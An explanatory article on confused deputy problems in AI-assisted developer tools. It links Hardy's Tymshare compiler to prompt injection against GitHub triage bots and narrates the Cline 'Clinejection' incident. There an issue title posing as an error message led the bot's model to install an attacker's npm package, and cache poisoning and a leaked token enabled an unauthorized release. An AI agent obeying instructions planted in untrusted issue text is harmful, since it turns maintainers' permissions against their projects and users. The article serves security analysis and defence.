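# Confused deputy problems in AI-assisted developer tools

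## AI bots in software repositories and the permissions they hold

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The problem predates the web, and it now affects software projects that run bots built on large language models. Such a bot reads bug reports and proposed changes, many of them from strangers, and it can add labels, write comments, edit files or run commands with permissions that the project's maintainers gave it. If a stranger gets the bot to treat a bug report as an instruction, the stranger can use those permissions too.

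Much of this happens on GitHub, the largest site for hosting and developing software. A project there keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files with their full history, which only the project's maintainers can change directly. Everyone else has to submit text through the site. In a public repository, any account holder can normally report a bug or request a feature by filing an issue, a numbered entry with a title and a description. To propose a change to the code, an outsider makes a personal copy of the repository (a fork), edits the copy and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the edits and has its own title and description. Outsiders can also comment on issues and pull requests.

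*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) contrasts issues and pull requests with a repository's README, its introductory file. Maintainers write the README and visitors' software reads it, whereas anyone can write issues and pull requests, which the maintainers' own agents read. An agent here is a language model that can call tools such as a shell or the GitHub interface. Some agents are triage bots, which label, deduplicate or answer new issues. Others review pull requests, run commands as part of a project's automated tests, or write code to resolve issues assigned to them.

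### From bug report to label

Suppose a user finds that a small image library crashes on file names with accented characters, and opens an issue. The project runs a triage bot.

When someone files the issue, GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, looks for a workflow that responds to issue events. A workflow is an automated job that the maintainers define in a file inside the repository. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, an issue event starts a workflow only if that file exists on the default branch, the main line of the project's code, so the person reporting the crash cannot supply their own workflow. GitHub then provides a runner, a temporary machine that runs the workflow's steps in order. GitHub normally discards the runner when the job ends, but jobs can pass files to later jobs through a shared cache.

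Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* that a workflow step either runs a command from the workflow file or calls a reusable package, which GitHub calls an action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action that starts their agent on the runner. The maintainers add a prompt containing the agent's instructions. They write it before they know what the issue will say, so they leave placeholders for the title and description. GitHub fills these in from the event's data when the workflow runs.

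Wang and colleagues give a simplified example of a labeller, adapted from one in OpenAI's Codex repository. Its prompt begins with an instruction to choose labels for the issue and ends with an instruction to return them in a fixed format, with the placeholders in between. Once GitHub fills in the placeholders, the complaint about accents appears in the middle of the maintainers' instructions, as part of one continuous text.

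The agent program on the runner sends this text to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers, along with a list of available tools. The model produces text and cannot access the repository directly. Some of that text may be a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as the labelling command, the issue's number and the word "bug". The agent program executes the call, appends the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model's output contains no more calls. Some projects keep the labelling command out of the loop. In the Codex example, the model returns a list of labels, and an ordinary script in a later job applies them.

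To label an issue, the runner must send GitHub a token, a secret string that grants its holder specified permissions. GitHub creates this token, called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for the workflow, and the maintainers can limit it, for instance to reading code and writing to issues. GitHub checks that the token permits the request before adding the label.

When a bot labels a crash report on GitHub, the reporter's text leads to an action that the reporter may have no permission to perform, because GitHub reserves labelling for people with a role in the project. Nothing has gone wrong in this case, since the maintainers installed the bot to do this. They therefore cannot solve the problem by forbidding outsiders any influence over what the bot does.

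The runner often holds valuable secrets besides the token. A repository can store secrets, such as the credential for publishing new releases, and a workflow can request them by name. An AI bot typically needs at least one, the key to an account with the model's provider.

### Which runs receive secrets

Each workflow file lists the events that start it, called triggers, and the trigger largely determines which permissions the run can hold. Pull requests have two triggers with almost the same name, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`, which allow different permissions.

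GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains why `pull_request` workflows get limited permissions when a contribution comes from a fork. GitHub makes a trial merge of the contribution with the project's code and takes the workflow file from the result, so the contributor may have rewritten the workflow. GitHub therefore gives the run a read-only token and withholds the project's other secrets, which leaves hostile code able to run but with little to steal.

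The read-only token made it very difficult to label or comment on pull requests from forks automatically, so GitHub added the `pull_request_target` trigger (GitHub, 2021). This trigger takes the workflow file from the default branch. The workflow also fetches code from that branch unless the file specifies another source. Because only the maintainers' code runs by default, GitHub considers it safe to supply secrets and a token with write access.

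Comment and issue triggers belong with the second trigger. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) warns that anyone's comment can start an `issue_comment` workflow, which then runs with the repository's token and secrets. An unofficial guide, *Triggers and Privilege* (2026), puts issue-triggered workflows in the same class.

| Trigger | Who can set it off | Workflow file comes from | Token | Other secrets |
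|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issues` (on filing) | Anyone who can file an issue | Default branch | Read and write, unless maintainers narrow it | Available |
| `issue_comment` | Anyone who can comment | Default branch | Read and write, unless maintainers narrow it | Available |
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone who can open a pull request | Trial merge with the contribution | Read only | Withheld |
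| `pull_request_target` | Anyone who can open a pull request | Default branch | Read and write, unless maintainers narrow it | Available |

Accidents with these triggers predate AI bots. The classic accident occurs when a workflow under `pull_request_target` fetches and runs a contributor's code, perhaps to test it, which gives a stranger's program access to the project's secrets. Fiedler and Larson, who work on security at the Python Software Foundation, observe that the unsafe version of such a file differs from the safe one by a single line. They also describe an April 2026 attack on the Python package elementary-data, which had a workflow that inserted the text of comments directly into a shell script. An attacker could therefore run commands by writing a comment, without getting the workflow to fetch any code. The attacker used the workflow's token to commit a malicious file and push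 a release tag, and the project's release process published the result.

GitHub has since tightened the defaults. GitHub (2026) announced in June that the standard step for fetching code would block the common unsafe patterns. From December 2, public repositories are also to block the `pull_request_target` trigger unless a policy expressly allows it, according to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

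Neither change affects the bot that labelled the report about accents, because it runs under `issues`. Projects that deploy an AI reviewer may also still want the riskier trigger, `pull_request_target`. The reviewer needs a key to its model, but under `pull_request`, contributions from forks run without the repository's secrets. A project that wants automatic reviews of strangers' code has to get the key to the agent another way. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on real workflows in throwaway repositories, using the AI providers' published configurations with one exception. It switched Google's Gemini workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` so that contributions from forks would run with the secrets.

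GitHub advises people who keep `pull_request_target` to have their workflows inspect a contributor's code only as data and never execute it. That rule is workable for an ordinary script, but an AI reviewer inspects code by passing it to a language model, which separates inspecting text from obeying it much less reliably.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model processes its input as a sequence of short text fragments called tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens that grant permissions. The operator's instructions, the stranger's issue and the results of earlier tool calls all enter the same sequence, and the model computes its next output from the whole of it. As a result, according to Nakibly and Babo, the model has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data. Older software often has one. For example, a program can send a database the structure of a query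 separately from the values that a user typed, so that the database never interprets those values as commands.

Developers send messages to chat models under labels such as "system", for the operator's instructions, and "user", for the input of whoever is using the service. The provider's software joins these messages into a single sequence, with special markers to show where each begins, and can prevent users from typing the markers themselves. The markers affect the model's output because developers train the model on many examples in which the right response gives priority to the system message. The model learns a tendency to do the same, but no separate component stops text under the "user" label from overriding text under the "system" label, in the way that an operating system refuses a forbidden write to a file regardless of how the program came to attempt it.

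The tendency is useful, and it has grown stronger. Isbarov and colleagues write that leading models increasingly resist instructions planted in the description of a pull request. They are more worried about configuration files, which an agent loads as the project's standing instructions. This resistance makes failures less frequent but does not rule them out, and an attacker who fails with one issue can file another. It is also unclear how much the labels could help in the Codex example, where the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's words arrive together in one prompt.

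Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input so that the model follows it against the operator's wishes. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model themselves, as a chatbot user might. Isbarov and colleagues trace this form to a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro, which showed that instructions in user-controlled input could hijack a language model. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in content the model was asked to process, such as a web page, an email or an issue. For this form, Isbarov's team cites Greshake and colleagues, who in 2023 demonstrated working attacks on Bing Chat and code-completion services through material the model retrieved from third parties.

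A triage bot is exposed to indirect prompt injection whenever it runs. If the report about accents had also included a sentence asking the bot to use its tools in some other way, that sentence would have entered the prompt by the same route. The attack on elementary-data required text that a shell would accept as a valid command, but Wang and colleagues stress that ordinary language can be enough to influence an agent. They also point out that a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files or commands, solves only part of the problem, because the attacker can still steer the agent towards things it is allowed to do. A bot that may only add labels can do no worse than add a wrong one, but a bot with a shell and a token that can write to the repository can do much more damage.

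### How many projects run such bots

In September 2026 Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's code for workflow files that refer to the main providers' actions and found about 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. These figures show wide adoption but are a poor measure of exposure, because they count files rather than projects, omit agents that workflows start by other means, and may include workflows that only a maintainer can start.

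Maintainers can also require their approval before a run begins, and GitHub may require it for a first-time contributor's pull request. Isbarov and colleagues treat approval as a different way of deploying the bot. Without approval, the agent does not run and the attack fails, but the contributor gets no automatic review. Once a maintainer approves the run, the agent reads the same text with the same permissions as it would if no approval were required.

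When the bot sends a request, GitHub checks what the bot's token permits. It can't determine which sentence in the prompt led to the request or who wrote that sentence. The bot therefore acts with the same permissions whether the idea came from the maintainers or from a stranger who filed an issue.

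## Hardy's compiler: the original confused deputy

In the 1970s, the same gap caused Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, to lose its billing records. Norm Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He calls it nearly true because he changed some inessential details.

One of the available programs was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. It was in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file for debugging output, and the compiler would write the output to that file.

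Tymshare's engineers then wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record this in a statistics file, STAT, which was also in SYSX. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license". The operating system let a program with this license write to files in its own home directory.

SYSX also contained BILL, which stored billing information. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

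Every permission check worked as designed. The customer had permission to run the compiler and to choose where the debugging output went. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, which contained BILL, so the operating system let it write to BILL. The rules did not depend on who had supplied the file's name.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want output there, and the directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another was added. In Hardy's view, the output code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler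 received its licence. To foresee this, an engineer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

### Two authorities and no way to choose

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler ran with its user's permissions, which it needed for the debugging output. The licence also let it write in SYSX, which it needed for the statistics. A request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use, and the operating system granted the request if either was sufficient. Permission that a program uses automatically, without specifying on whose behalf it acts, is called ambient authority.

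Tymshare's first remedy was a system call that let a program "switch hats" by selecting one authority before it made a request. If the compiler had opened the debugging file under the customer's authority, the system would have correctly refused to open BILL. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides file access. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

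Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both name a resource and carry permission to use it. A program cannot create a capability by spelling out a file name. It has to receive one from someone who already holds it. In Hardy's redesign, the compiler has a capability for STAT from the start, and a customer who wants debugging output gives it a capability for the destination file. The compiler uses its own capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output.

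The attack now fails at its first step. The customer has no capability to BILL, so they cannot pass one to the compiler. Supplying the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler no longer turns names into files. The customer also cannot redirect the debugging output to STAT, since only the statistics code uses the compiler's capability to that file.

Unix has a partial equivalent in the file descriptor, a handle to a file that a program has already opened. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a small launcher program that opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher runs with only the customer's permissions, it cannot open the billing file, so the compiler never receives a descriptor for it.

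Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than their conventional equivalents and performed very well. He gives no measurements, and he was then senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. He also warns that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

Capabilities do not protect every deputy, even among ordinary programs. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves this for a small model programming language. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly hands the deputy a reference to the target, but they do not stop some in which the attacker's influence is implicit. Suppose the compiler offered an option to reset the statistics. A customer who chose it would pass no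 reference to STAT, yet would still determine how the compiler used its own capability to that file. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs under which capabilities prevent all such attacks, but these would make the language useless for almost every practical purpose. A contributor to *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list discussion, argues less formally that a deputy that identifies things only by capabilities is safe, but that many normal deputies cannot work that way.

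### Why access lists fall short

Perhaps Tymshare's licence was too broad. Many systems give each file an access list of the users and programs that may read or write it. If Tymshare had put the compiler on STAT's list but not BILL's, the billing records would have survived.

Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists do not solve the problem, but he gives the hint that STAT needs protection too. A customer can destroy the statistics by naming STAT as the destination for debugging output. That write and a legitimate write to add statistics come from the same program, running for the same customer, and go to the same file. A list of who may write to which file must therefore allow both or refuse both, although only the legitimate one should be allowed.

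In some later versions of the story, including the one in the Texas slides, the compiler itself updates the billing file. In those versions, a narrower licence would not protect even the billing data, because the compiler needs access to it.

In a March 2026 mailing-list thread, *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, writes that a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". The debugging output fits that definition because the customer chose the file, but the statistics do not, because the file's name was built into the compiler. Software developers often think narrower permissions are the cure, which Karp calls a common misunderstanding. He writes that limiting a program to the permissions it needs solves other problems, and that badly checked input is not the cause either.

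In *ACLs don't* (2009), Tyler Close argues that access control lists (ACLs) cannot produce correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two parties, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass from one party to the next. At Tymshare, for example, the customer sent a file name to the compiler, which sent the same name to the operating system. The second message did not record that the customer had chosen the name, so when the operating system checked its rules, it could not distinguish the customer's choice from the compiler's own.

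Not everyone accepts the wider case for capabilities. A critic in a mailing-list thread titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, about a paper defending capabilities, complains that the paper picks examples that suit them and that reversing some of these examples would favour access lists. Adam Barth, answering advocates of capabilities on a web-standards list in 2009, wrote that he knew of no experiment or data that could settle the issue. These objections concern which approach is the better foundation for a whole system, and they do not make the two requests to write to STAT any easier to tell apart.

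Close's examples come from the web and include cross-site request forgery. When a user logs in to a site, the site typically gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests so the user doesn't have to log in again. According to the W3C, the web's main standards body, cookies have traditionally been a form of ambient authority. Browsers attached them to every request to the site, regardless of where the request came from.

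Suppose a user logs in to a bank and then visits a hostile page in another tab. Code on the page makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the request looks like one from the customer, and the bank carries it out. The browser is the deputy here, and the attack works without the attacker ever seeing the cookie.

*draft-west-first-party-cookies* (West and Goodwin, 2016) proposed a defence that does not use capabilities. A site can mark a cookie as "same-site", and the browser then leaves it off requests that other sites initiate. This works because the browser can determine which site a request came from. In effect, the defence restores the information that Close says access lists lose.

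### From the compiler to the triage bot

Several security researchers now apply Hardy's term to agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a coding agent as a confused deputy because the model names files and commands, and the software around it acts on them with the user's privileges. A triage bot also fits this pattern.

| | Hardy's compiler | Triage bot |
|---|---|---|
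| Deputy | The compiler | The agent program on the runner, with its model |
| Own authority | Licence to write in SYSX | The workflow's token and secrets |
| Caller | A customer running the compiler | A stranger filing an issue |
| Designated object | The file named for debugging output | Any label, file or command that the issue leads the model to name |
| Misuse | Overwriting the billing file | An action the maintainers did not want, such as running the stranger's command |

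A bot with ambient authority closely matches the confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user U lacks some privilege, a deputy D has it, U sends D a request, and D exercises the privilege as a result. For a right *r* over an object *o*, the first two conditions are (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(U) and (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(D).

This definition covers too much. A bot that correctly labels the report about accented file names meets all four conditions, because the reporter has no permission to add labels. So does Hardy's compiler when it records accurate statistics about a customer's program. Rajani and colleagues address this by letting the deputy "endorse" parts of a program to declare that it is willing to act on someone else's behalf there, and they exclude those parts from their definition of an attack. The maintainers of a triage bot would likewise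 have to specify which of its actions strangers may cause. Labelling is presumably one of them, but a permission check cannot use an instruction to choose a suitable label to determine which label is suitable.

The compiler also had a fixed interface. It treated one piece of the customer's input as a file name, and the attack misused that argument. If a comment in the source code said to delete BILL, the compiler would ignore it. With a triage bot, however, any sentence in an issue can affect which tool the model calls and with what values. An engineer could have listed every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, though Hardy thought it laborious to examine them all, but nobody can list every sentence that might lead a model to run a command.

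The capability remedy is also harder to apply to a bot that acts on issues filed by strangers. Hardy's customer handed over a capability with the request, which limited what the compiler could do with the debugging output. A stranger who files an issue provides only text, so the maintainers have to supply the bot's capabilities themselves. This is manageable for a labeller, since they can give it a capability to label the new issue and nothing else. A bot that fixes bugs must choose which files to edit after reading the stranger's description, so it needs capabilities to files that the stranger can influence it to change.

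Bouras and colleagues tested how far such restrictions help. Before the agent reads any file, their system uses the developer's request and the project's file names to work out which files and commands the task needs. The planted action ran in 3 of 75 trials under this system, and in 33 to 47 of 75 under three looser arrangements. They acknowledge that an injection can still misuse authority deliberately given to the agent that reads it. Their method also starts from a request written by the developer, whereas a triage bot starts from a stranger's issue and has only the maintainers' standing prompt as trusted input.

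Agents also work in many steps. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) argues that capabilities handle the classical case of a single call, but that a program acting over several steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once. A bot might have one capability to read a private file and another to post a comment, each for a good reason. If an issue led the bot to use both in turn, the bot could publish the file without exceeding its permissions at any step.

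*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes giving an agent a tool from authorizing each use of it. An audit of three agent frameworks found that all of them let developers choose an agent's tools, but none, by default, checked the values in each call against a policy and blocked those the policy did not permit. In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, Mellafe Zuvic supplied a fixed model output that called for changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain, one of the three frameworks, made the change. A separate check blocked the same call because the account was not on a list that the operator had written in advance and the model could not alter. Such a list is easy to write when only one account is correct, but a maintainer cannot list the right labels for an issue that nobody has filed yet.

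### An inherently confusable deputy

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending a database its commands and a user's values separately. David C warns security engineers not to expect a similar fix for prompt injection, because a language model has no such separation. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, he argues, but can only reduce the risk from a language model and limit the damage.

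He advises designers to assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use its tools directly. Ordinary code, rather than another model, should constrain what the system does. Operators should also log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. If the remaining risk is too high for an application, a language model may be a poor fit for it.

The post argues from how models work and reports no experiments. In tests, models differ considerably in how often they follow injected instructions. Mellafe Zuvic summarizes a companion benchmark in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as necessary to the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in about 60 per cent of trials and 15 leading models in about 19 per cent. One leading model never attempted it. That result is encouraging, but the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks,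 so another wording might still succeed, and David C's claim is about whether anyone can rule that out.

A more hopeful view is that the classical remedy carries over to AI tools if every piece of text keeps a record of its origin. Rajani and colleagues gave this view a formal basis by proving that, in their model language, tracking the origin of values prevents confused deputy attacks with fewer restrictions than capabilities require. At Tymshare, such a system would have recorded that the customer supplied the debugging file's name and the compiler supplied the name STAT. The operating system could then have checked each request against the permissions of whoever supplied the name. It would have refused the customer's request to write to BILL, and it could have distinguished the compiler's own request to write to STAT from a customer's, which an access list must treat alike.

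For a triage bot, software outside the model can easily mark an issue as a stranger's text. But any tool call the model then produces may depend on anything in the input. A cautious system must therefore assume that the stranger influenced every call the model makes after reading the issue, and allow only what the stranger could have done alone.

David C recommends nearly the same rule, which he takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. He and the advocates of tracking can agree on this safeguard while disagreeing about whether prompt injection has a cure. The safeguard limits what a confused model can do but doesn't make the model harder to confuse.

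Applied strictly, the rule would stop the triage bot from labelling the report about accents, because the reporter cannot add labels. The maintainers would have to make an exception that lets a stranger's text cause the bot to label that stranger's own issue, which amounts to an endorsement in Rajani's sense. The exception is safe only if the bot can reach nothing more valuable than labels, a condition that became important for the coding tool Cline in February 2026. Bots with more ambitious jobs would need more exceptions, unless their designers can record where data came from more precisely than "the stranger may have influenced this". CaMeL, a design David C cites, is meant to do this by separating the choice of actions from the handling of untrusted data.

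## Cline's issue triage bot and the unauthorized release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in a code editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a triage bot to the project's GitHub repository. Until they removed it seven weeks later, anyone with a GitHub account might have been able to use an issue title to obtain the credentials that Cline uses to publish its software. On 17 February 2026 someone used one of those credentials to release a version of Cline that installed a second program on users' machines.

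Most of the detail comes from two accounts. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) is by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw in late December, and its title has become the usual name for the incident. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account, published a week after the release. The two agree on how the flaw worked, but neither establishes that the person behind the release exploited it.

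### A shell behind a narrow token

The bot ran Anthropic's Claude Code Action each time someone filed an issue. Cline wanted to automate first replies and save its maintainers work, so it enabled an option that let any GitHub user start the agent, even without write access. The agent could read, write and edit files, search and fetch web pages, and run shell commands. Its prompt described the model as the project's first responder for issues and, like the Codex labeller's prompt, used a placeholder to insert the submitter's issue title.

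The workflow's token was much more limited. According to Rizwan, it could read the repository and write to issues, so the bot could not push code. Khan found only one other secret that the bot could reach directly, the key to Cline's Anthropic account. Anyone who reviewed only these permissions would have expected an attack to lead only to odd issue comments and perhaps a large bill for model use.

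But a token's settings limit only the requests made with that token. The shell let the agent run any program on the runner, and any program there could also reach the repository's build cache, which the token's settings did not cover.

### From an issue title to outside code

Khan wrote an issue title that imitated an error message and told the model to install a helper package before continuing the triage. The package was a modified copy of Cline's own code, stored in a fork. npm, the standard tool and registry for JavaScript packages, automatically runs any installation script included in a package. The model's single, routine-looking command therefore ran a script that the model had never read.

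The package's source also looked legitimate, because a stranger's package could appear to come from Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes a fork's contents available through the original repository's address, even after the owner deletes the fork.

Khan tested the title on a separate copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic key and changing the workflow only to get more detailed logs. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran the installation every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. It was a recent model from a leading developer, so its compliance is in tension with the finding by Isbarov and colleagues that such models increasingly resist planted instructions. It may have complied partly because coding agents routinely install packages and the title didn't ask for anything obviously harmful.

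The model had no further part in the attack after that command. Any hostile program on the runner could have taken the remaining steps, and Khan stresses that researchers had already documented each of them.

### How the build cache linked the bot to the release job

Downloading a project's many libraries for every build takes time, so GitHub lets a job save a folder in a cache for later jobs to restore. Each entry has a key, a name that the workflow file constructs. Cline's nightly release job built its keys from the runner's operating system and a fingerprint of the file that lists the exact library versions. Both were public, so an outsider could work out the keys in advance.

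According to GitHub's documentation, a job searches for cache entries first in its own branch and then in the default branch. The triage bot ran on the default branch, as issue workflows always do, and so did the nightly release job. The two jobs therefore shared a cache, although they had very different secrets.

Maintainers had little reason to notice this. Khan points out that any workflow can write to the cache, even if its file never mentions caching. GitHub gives every run a separate credential for this purpose, and it acknowledged in a later reform proposal that it does so regardless of the permissions set in the workflow file. Narrowing the bot's token further would not have restricted its write access to the cache, which was ambient authority that the maintainers had never knowingly granted.

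Cache entries can't be overwritten, and the bot's token lacked permission to delete them, so an attacker had to get GitHub to delete them instead. Each repository gets 10 GB of free cache. When a repository exceeds its limit, GitHub automatically evicts the entries that have gone unused for longest (GitHub, 2025). A program on the triage runner could upload more than 10 GB of junk, wait for GitHub to evict the legitimate entries, and save its own under the same keys.

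The accounts differ on how long the wait was. Khan writes that since November 2025 GitHub has evicted entries as soon as a repository goes over the limit, and Rizwan repeats this. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) describes a smaller change, from one check every 24 hours to one every hour. Khan reports using immediate eviction in several other disclosures, which suggests the wait is short in practice. Hourly checks would also have been quick enough at Cline, because the release job ran only once a night, at about 2 a.m. UTC. An attacker who missed the moment of eviction could also file another issue. Khan says the technique was much harder under the old daily check.

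Khan had earlier published Cacheract, a demonstration program that automates this kind of attack. When a job restores one of Cacheract's cache entries, the entry supplies a folder of libraries and also replaces a file belonging to the standard step that fetches a project's code. That step has a clean-up stage at the end of every job, which the replaced file causes to run the attacker's program. If Cline's nightly job restored such an entry, the program would run alongside the publishing credentials.

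The nightly job would then be a second confused deputy, though not quite like Hardy's compiler at Tymshare, where the customer chose the file name. The Cline maintainers' own workflow chose the key, and the attacker changed what was stored under it, so handling names more carefully would not have helped. The job needed a record of who had written the entry. Several participants in the discussion of GitHub's proposal asked for that information, complaining that a workflow restores an entry with little indication of where it came from.

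trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* describes an attacker who took the same route without an AI bot, starting from an ordinary pull request. That attack needed a workflow that would run a contributor's code, whereas Cline's bot let a stranger start from an issue title.

### Nightly credentials that could publish production releases

Cline published production releases for most users and nightly releases for people who wanted the newest code. Its production release workflow did not use the cache. Cline also told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which it said had reduced the exposure. But the nightly job held credentials as powerful as those of the production workflow.

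Cline distributed its editor extension through two marketplaces, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which serves related editors. Both issue tokens for a publisher rather than for a particular extension. Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one publisher identity, so a token for nightly releases could also publish production releases. npm can restrict a token to a single package, but this could not separate the nightly and production versions of Cline's command-line tool because both used the same package name.

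The approval rule had a similar gap. It applied to a workflow on GitHub, but a registry accepts a release from anyone who presents a valid token. Someone who stole a token could publish from any computer without starting Cline's workflow or asking for approval.

The extension was the more dangerous target. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs, and many editors update their extensions automatically. An extension runs with its user's full permissions, often on a machine that holds source code and login keys. Khan was referring to a compromised extension when warning that malware could reach millions of developers. The unauthorized release went out through npm and did not affect the extensions.

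### An unanswered report and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private channel for security reports and by email to Cline's security address. Another researcher raised it in Cline's chat forum. Khan wrote to one of the developers on 8 January and messaged the chief executive on 18 January. He sent a last email on 7 February and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. According to Rizwan, within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and begun to replace its credentials.

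The replacement failed for npm because someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. The team checked npm's management page for the organization, but the page showed no active tokens and did not list the exposed one.

On 10 February an anonymous emailer claimed to Khan that they had Cline's npm and OpenVSX credentials and that these still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline. The next day Cline said that it had revoked all three publishing credentials, audited every release since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, and found no unauthorized releases. The audit was sound as far as anyone has shown, but it could reveal only whether someone had already used a stolen token, not whether the token still worked. Cline later told Khan that he had been right and that it should have looked into the warning more carefully.

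The public evidence doesn't show whether the email's sender was exaggerating about OpenVSX. Rizwan writes that Cline replaced the OpenVSX token on 9 February, the day before the email, and no unauthorized extension appeared.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm releases, flagged it 14 minutes later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that Cline's earlier releases had used trusted publishing. Under that system, GitHub vouches for a workflow run, npm accepts the release on that basis, and users can trace the package to its source code. Version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary account and had no record linking it to its source code.

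Trusted publishing could have prevented the release if Cline had made it compulsory. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers from the package's public records that Cline had enabled trusted publishing without disabling the older kind of token, although npm strongly recommends disabling it. The old token could therefore still publish a release, even though regular releases no longer used it.

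Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. Seven minutes later it marked 2.3.0 as deprecated, which warns users against installing it but does not delete it. It then revoked the right token. Version 2.3.0 had been current for about eight hours.

### What version 2.3.0 did

Cline compared the package with the previous release, 2.2.3, and found that only one file had changed. The intruder had raised the version number and added an installation script that downloaded and installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The Cline program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the earlier one. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also shows changes in only that file.

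Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads. This looks like normal traffic for the period, since Plate counted 418,545 downloads of all versions in the month to 17 February, or an average of roughly 4,650 every eight hours. Nobody has published the number of computers affected, which may be well below 4,000 because automated build systems also download packages.

Opinions differ on how much harm the release did. Rizwan calls OpenClaw legitimate and says it posed no security risk. Likhith considers it an unusually valuable implant because it can have access to a user's terminal and files and can install a background service that survives a restart. He also cites a serious flaw in versions older than 2026.1.29, but the script fetched the latest version, which by mid-February should have included the fix. Plate thought the release had "more the character of a prank than a serious attack" and found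 that the script neither installed nor started the background service. An idle copy of OpenClaw would have done little on most machines.

The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. That rating fits this package, but not the access used to publish it. SafeDep notes that the same installation script could have delivered a program that stole passwords.

### How the attacker obtained the token

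Cline has admitted that the bot's configuration was dangerous and that an intruder had a working npm token. Evidence is missing for the steps between the configuration and the token.

Khan tested only the beginning of the chain. On his mirror, he showed that an issue title could make the bot run outside code. He inferred the rest from Cline's workflow files and his experience of cache poisoning elsewhere. After the release, he added a statement that he had not conducted overt testing on Cline's repository. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces part of that statement.

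He did find signs that someone had gone further. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release runs failed with no output in the clean-up stage that Cacheract hijacks. The nightly npm job failed in the same way. Khan says that such failures are extremely rare in legitimate runs, but that a faulty copy of Cacheract causes them. He concluded that someone had apparently poisoned Cline's caches, perhaps with his own tool.

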